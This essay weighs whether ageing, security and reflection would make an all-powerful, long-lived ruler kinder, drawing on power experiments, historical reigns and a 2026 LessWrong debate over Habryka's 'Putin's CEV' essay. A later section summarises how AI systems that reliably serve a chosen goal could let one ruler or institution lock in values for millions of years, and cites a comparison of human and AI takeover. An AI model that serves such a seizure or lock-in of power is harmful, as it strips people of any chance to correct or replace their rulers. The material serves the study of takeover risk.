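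The formula uses the logarithm of years in office, so the change from year 10 to year 100 equals the change from year 1 to year 10. Taken literally, it implies that a thousand-year reign would reduce freedom of assembly by about 0.6 SD, half the difference between the two kinds of regime. That calculation is only a little more trustworthy than the prediction of monthly wars. But if it is roughly right, the number of people a ruler has to please matters more to his subjects than how long he has ruled.

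### Whether power changes people

Political records can't show whether power changed a ruler or whether he was always like that and now has less to fear. Researchers can test the effect of power in experiments by assigning it at random. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked some students to write about a time when they had power over someone, and others about a time when someone had power over them. The students then drew a capital E on their own foreheads. Of those who had recalled having power, 33 per cent drew it the right way round for themselves and backwards for anyone facing them, compared with 12 per cent of the others. The researchers concluded that power makes people worse at taking another person's point of view.

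Research of this kind has replicated badly. Many Labs 3 (2016), a project in which about 20 universities repeated ten published findings, reran an experiment from the same paper and found no effect of recalling power. In 2015, Eva Ranehill and colleagues tested 200 people and failed to replicate an earlier claim that standing in an expansive "power pose" raises testosterone and the appetite for risk. These failures don't show that power is harmless, because writing about power for five minutes is a very weak substitute for having it.

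In an experiment with real money, Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) let leaders enrich themselves at the expense of their group. Leaders with more followers and more discretion did so more often. People who had scored as honest behaved better, but power affected them too. This is some evidence that power changes people, or at least that it exposes them to temptation that ordinary honesty doesn't withstand.

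Other work suggests that power mostly amplifies people's existing traits. In 2001 Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh seated students in either a professor's chair or a visitor's chair. In the professor's chair, students who generally looked after other people's needs became more considerate, and students who kept track of favours became more selfish. The result came from small samples and a subtle cue, the type of experiment that has fared worst in replications. An hour-long experiment also can't show what happens to someone whom nobody has contradicted for 30 years.

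### Reigns that hardened and reigns that softened

History offers much longer exposures to power. At 20, the future emperor Augustus joined two allies in drawing up lists of Romans to be killed, with hundreds of names on them. By late middle age he was known for pardoning people who plotted against him. The philosopher Seneca, writing some 40 years after Augustus died, praised his later mildness but refused to call it mercy, because he thought it was cruelty that had worn itself out. (It is the same question as whether the retired brawler is tired or sorry, and nobody could settle it then either.)

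Mao Zedong launched the Cultural Revolution at 72, after 17 years in power. The famine his policies caused had already killed tens of millions of people by then, so the Cultural Revolution does not clearly show that he grew harsher with age. Francisco Franco had tens of thousands of his opponents executed during and after the Spanish Civil War, but his rule was far less bloody by the 1960s. He still had five men shot in 1975, when he was 82, less than two months before he died.

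Bertoli and colleagues use the Austrian emperor Franz Joseph, who ruled from age 18 to 86, as an example of youthful rashness. At 23 he broke with Russia during the Crimean War, against the strong advice of the 80-year-old statesman Metternich, and the rivalry that followed helped lead him into the First World War at 83. But one could as easily cite his decision to go to war at 83 as evidence that six decades of experience were not enough to cure his rashness.

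Anyone can add examples to this list in either direction. Rulers who changed dramatically are easier to remember than those who stayed the same, and it is easy to pick a measure of harshness that fits a case after looking at it. Franco softened if we count executions, but he never allowed a free election. A ruler who has killed all his rivals by 50 may also kill fewer people at 70 even if his values haven't changed. A fairer test would take every ruler who lasted at least, say, 30 years and have historians score each decade by rules fixed in advance. Even then, the longest cases would fall well short of centuries. Louis XIV of France, who had the longest well-documented reign of any sovereign, was king for 72 years, starting at the age of four.

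### The case for trusting a ruler with everything

A ruler who lived for centuries with advanced technology might, unlike any of these men, face no rivals, no approaching death and no shortages. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, considered this case in April 2026 in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*. He imagines a powerful person who faces no pressure to hold on to power, has an AI that does what he wants, and can learn anything and make himself wiser. Habryka's best guess is that the vast majority of people in that position, including dictators, would want a world full of happy, interesting lives. In his view, they have friends and people they love, and they share most people's sense of beauty.

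Habryka claims that a future shaped by Putin's values, after reflection, would be far better than one with nothing of value in it or one shaped by minds that have little in common with ours. He would still much rather have his own values extrapolated than Putin's, and he opposes handing the future to whoever races for it fastest. Tom Davidson, in *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (2025), doubts even that comparison, partly because a person who seized power would probably be unusually ruthless. In a comment on Habryka's essay, Thane Ruthenis says that human extinction would be better than giving Putin such power.

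Habryka's first premise is that much of what looks like evil in rulers is what they must do to stay in power. If so, rulers should become kinder as they become more secure. But the evidence on years in office suggests that, at least over the first decade, autocrats become safer while allowing less freedom. This isn't a decisive objection, because ten years in office is a long way from complete safety, and repression may be what made those rulers safer. Still, the security that real autocrats achieve hasn't been enough to make them kinder.

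Hereditary rulers offer another rough check, because many didn't have to fight for power. A commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a reply to Habryka posted in May 2026, looked through historical examples of kings who had lived fairly free of pressure. About half seemed to have ruled well, while nobles had controlled the others and used them for selfish ends. Another commenter pointed out that "the good king deceived by his advisers" is a story that suits kings. The search was also informal, and one person chose the cases by hand, so it is subject to selection bias.

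### How many rulers would want cruelty for its own sake

Habryka's second premise is that very few people would still want others to suffer after thinking it through. He argues that competition for high office selects mainly for competence, and he guesses that Putin is worse than about 90 per cent of people, which is bad but not extraordinary. The May reply disputes both points. Its author guesses that somewhere between 5 and 50 per cent of people would go on hurting others even if they felt perfectly secure, and expects them to be over-represented at the top because people rising to power must often choose between hurting someone and losing an opportunity.

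These two guesses combine in a simple way. If a share p of the population would remain cruel, and cruel people are k times as likely as others to gain supreme power, then:

chance that the ruler is cruel = kp ÷ (kp + 1 − p)

| Share of people who would remain cruel | No advantage in gaining power (k = 1) | Three times as likely | Ten times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 34% |
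| 50% | 50% | 75% | 91% |

The top row roughly matches the view of an optimistic commenter, who guesses that about 1 per cent of people have more sadism than empathy and puts the risk for a supreme ruler at about 10 per cent. Most of the disagreement is therefore about numbers that nobody has measured well.

The advantage in gaining power may be smaller for sadists than for people who simply don't care. One commenter compared this to baseball, where players have to run but loving to run doesn't help much. A politician may need to be willing to ruin a colleague, but enjoying it could be a handicap, since it damages his reputation and tempts him to waste effort on revenge. Another commenter replied that people who love running practise it more. The distinction matters because a callous ruler with unlimited wealth could let everyone else live well without giving up anything himself.

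Callousness and cruelty therefore carry different risks. Ruthenis thinks rulers are selected mainly for callousness, and that a callous ruler might keep most of the available resources to prolong his own life, with a small circle of people living and dying at his whim. Habryka answers that most people want children and grandchildren, which would be enough to eventually fill the future with people.

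*What is malevolence?*, an essay on dark traits and the long-term future, puts psychopathy and narcissistic personality disorder at about 2 per cent of the population each, or somewhat more. It also cites an online survey of more than 37,000 people in which over 16 per cent agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if they had to suffer too. The respondents were visitors to a website about dark personalities, not a random sample, and some who agreed may have had in mind one person they resented. In other research the essay cites, even people with strong dark traits rated those traits as unlikeable on the whole, so some of them might choose to lose them, but others endorse their cruelty and see no reason to change.

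Ageing offers little reassurance about this group, since Harpur and Hare's prison study gave no sign that callousness fades.

### Why the amount of cruelty matters

Habryka accepts that some rulers would take revenge, but argues that the harm would stay small next to the good they did. A ruler who hates someone could torture that person forever, which is horrible, but he has no reason to create a trillion copies of his victim. If he wants admiring crowds or armies to defeat, he could have artificial minds built for the purpose, and Habryka expects that minds designed so narrowly would be unable to suffer.

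The weak point in this argument is that a convincing imitation of suffering might not satisfy a sadist. According to *What is malevolence?*, experiments suggest that sadistic people care whether the victim is really suffering. One of Habryka's critics adds that obsessive hatred isn't calculated, so a man who is furious that Bob can't suffer any more might make copies of him simply because there is nothing else left to do. Habryka doubts that anyone would endorse such a compulsion after reflection, and puts the chance that Putin actively enjoys torture at about 3 per cent.

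Fanatics could do as much harm without enjoying it. David Althaus, who has written on malevolent leaders with Tobias Baumann, worries about fanatical ideologies as well as cruel personalities, because such ideologies treat doubt as a sin. The same person can also have dark traits and sincere convictions. *What is malevolence?* gives the example of Stalin, who repeatedly risked prison and death for communism. Habryka expects people to lose their false beliefs as they learn more, and with them the wish to punish unbelievers. Ruthenis replies that someone who has spent a lifetime believing in hell may come to feel that a just world must contain one, and may still feel this after losing faith in God.

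### Whether a ruler would reflect at all

Zach Stein-Perlman, another critic, thinks Putin would most likely never go through any such process, because people dislike changing their minds and may not listen to an AI that tells them they have been wicked. Habryka finds this hard to imagine over millennia, because Putin understands the value of intelligence and information, would have all the time he wanted, and would need to make a deliberate effort to stay the same for so long.

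But a ruler could become far more intelligent and use the extra intelligence to run his empire, without ever examining his values. People in the enhancement surveys were similarly keener to improve their memories than their kindness. This is probably the weakest step in Habryka's argument, and he concedes part of it, saying that in most scenarios where Putin gained such power, events would go much less sensibly than in his example.

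A ruler might also choose to make his present values unchangeable. One commenter on the May reply thinks few people would do something so odd. Another answers that religious believers might, to make sure they never lose their faith, and describes a milder safeguard that many people might find sensible. If your future self ever did something you would now find abhorrent, the safeguard would restore your mind to its present state and let you work out what went wrong. A short trial period would be enough to catch a sudden mistake, but catching a slow drift of the Gandhi kind would require a long one. If a bigot used the safeguard, it would also undo any improvement that he now considers abhorrent.

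*Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* argues that the values a person ends up with could depend on the order in which they gain new abilities. Its example is Hitler with godlike powers. If he first gained perfect knowledge of economics, sociology and psychology, he might realise that he had blamed the Jews for things they hadn't done, and give up his hatred. If he first gained control over his own mind, he might notice that learning could change him, and so make his hatred permanent before he learned anything.

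A commenter objects that this misreads the original proposal for coherent extrapolated volition, which covers all the paths a person's thinking might take and treats wide disagreement between them as a sign that the person has no settled answer. This is a fair defence of the definition, but it doesn't help the subjects of an actual ruler, because he will have his experiences in only one order.

### When nobody succeeds the ruler

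Today, people who can't change a dictator's mind can still outlive him. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), describes succession as a serious weakness of totalitarian regimes. The Soviet Union became less murderous after Stalin died, as did China after Mao. A ruler who didn't age would remove this chance for change, even if his character never got worse.

Democracies provide better evidence that replacing leaders is useful in itself. *Electoral Turnovers* (Marx, Pons and Rollet, 2022) compares narrow defeats of incumbents with narrow victories in presidential and parliamentary elections since 1945. Countries performed better after the incumbent lost, and differences in characteristics between challengers and incumbents did not explain the improvement. Nobody can run the same comparison on dictators, whose successors are sometimes worse. Still, if a ruler mellowed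 slightly each century, the total change would have to be large to make up for the loss of every successor who might have been better.

An ageless dictator could still lose power to a coup, an assassin or an invasion. If he had a 2 per cent chance of losing power each year, he would have about a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century and a 0.004 per cent chance of lasting five centuries. Long life leads to value lock-in only if something also removes most of these risks.

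### Preserving values without the ruler

A dictator now depends on soldiers and officials who have wishes of their own and eventually die. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, considers how artificial general intelligence (AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human) might change that. If AI systems did all the work of these soldiers and officials, and if people had learned how to make such systems reliably pursue a chosen goal, the dictator would no longer need anyone's loyalty.

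The values could be stored digitally, in many copies with automatic error correction, perhaps including a working copy of the ruler's brain. Whenever a new kind of question came up, the institution could start a fresh copy, explain the situation and ask for a decision. It could also brief several copies in different ways and let them debate or vote, so that no single version drifted far. It could reset the AI systems that did routine work to a tested state. A sufficiently cautious institution could forbid any philosophical thinking that might change its mind.

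Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that an institution like this, once it dominated the world, could feasibly pursue almost any set of values for millions of years and perhaps trillions. They say little about how likely this is. They note that few people might choose to build an institution whose goals they could never revise. But they think values might settle without much deliberate effort if nobody died, technology had stopped advancing and AI served every goal equally well.

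An arrangement like this could make the ruler's ageing irrelevant. Suppose he has his brain copied at 50, and by 250 he has become gentler and wants to release his prisoners. If the institution takes its orders from the copy, the prisoners stay in prison. If it takes them from the living man, any change in his character affects his subjects, for better or worse.

### Growing older and idealised reflection

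Habryka's argument is about what someone would want after learning more and thinking longer, not what they will want after living longer. A computer could in principle extrapolate a person's values in an afternoon. A man could also live for 500 years, hear only praise and never think seriously about whether he was right. Ageing as we know it brings tiredness, grandchildren and fear of death as well as experience, and a careful account of what someone would want on reflection might have to leave out most of those.

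Evidence on ageing therefore bears on some premises of the dispute much more than on others.

| Premise | What evidence on ageing and tenure adds |
|---|---|
| Older leaders are less warlike | Good support in democracies, from close elections, though the cause is unclear |
| Rulers behave badly mainly because they are insecure | Some evidence against it, from autocrats' first decade or so in office |
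| Few people would want cruelty after reflection | Almost none, because nobody has measured values after that kind of reflection |
| A ruler would choose to reflect | Weak evidence against it, since values change less by middle age |
| Rulers would leave their values open to change | None |

The evidence in the fourth row comes from people with ordinary lifespans and no superhuman adviser, so it may not hold for someone who has both centuries and excellent advice. Habryka and his critics differ most on the third premise, and testing it would take a different kind of study. Habryka suggests a survey on a related question, whether people would want to go on believing things that are false. Researchers could also follow powerful people who have retired safely and with money, to see whether they come to regret what they did. Former dictators in comfortable exile would be an obvious place to start,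 though there are few of them and they have strong reasons to lie.
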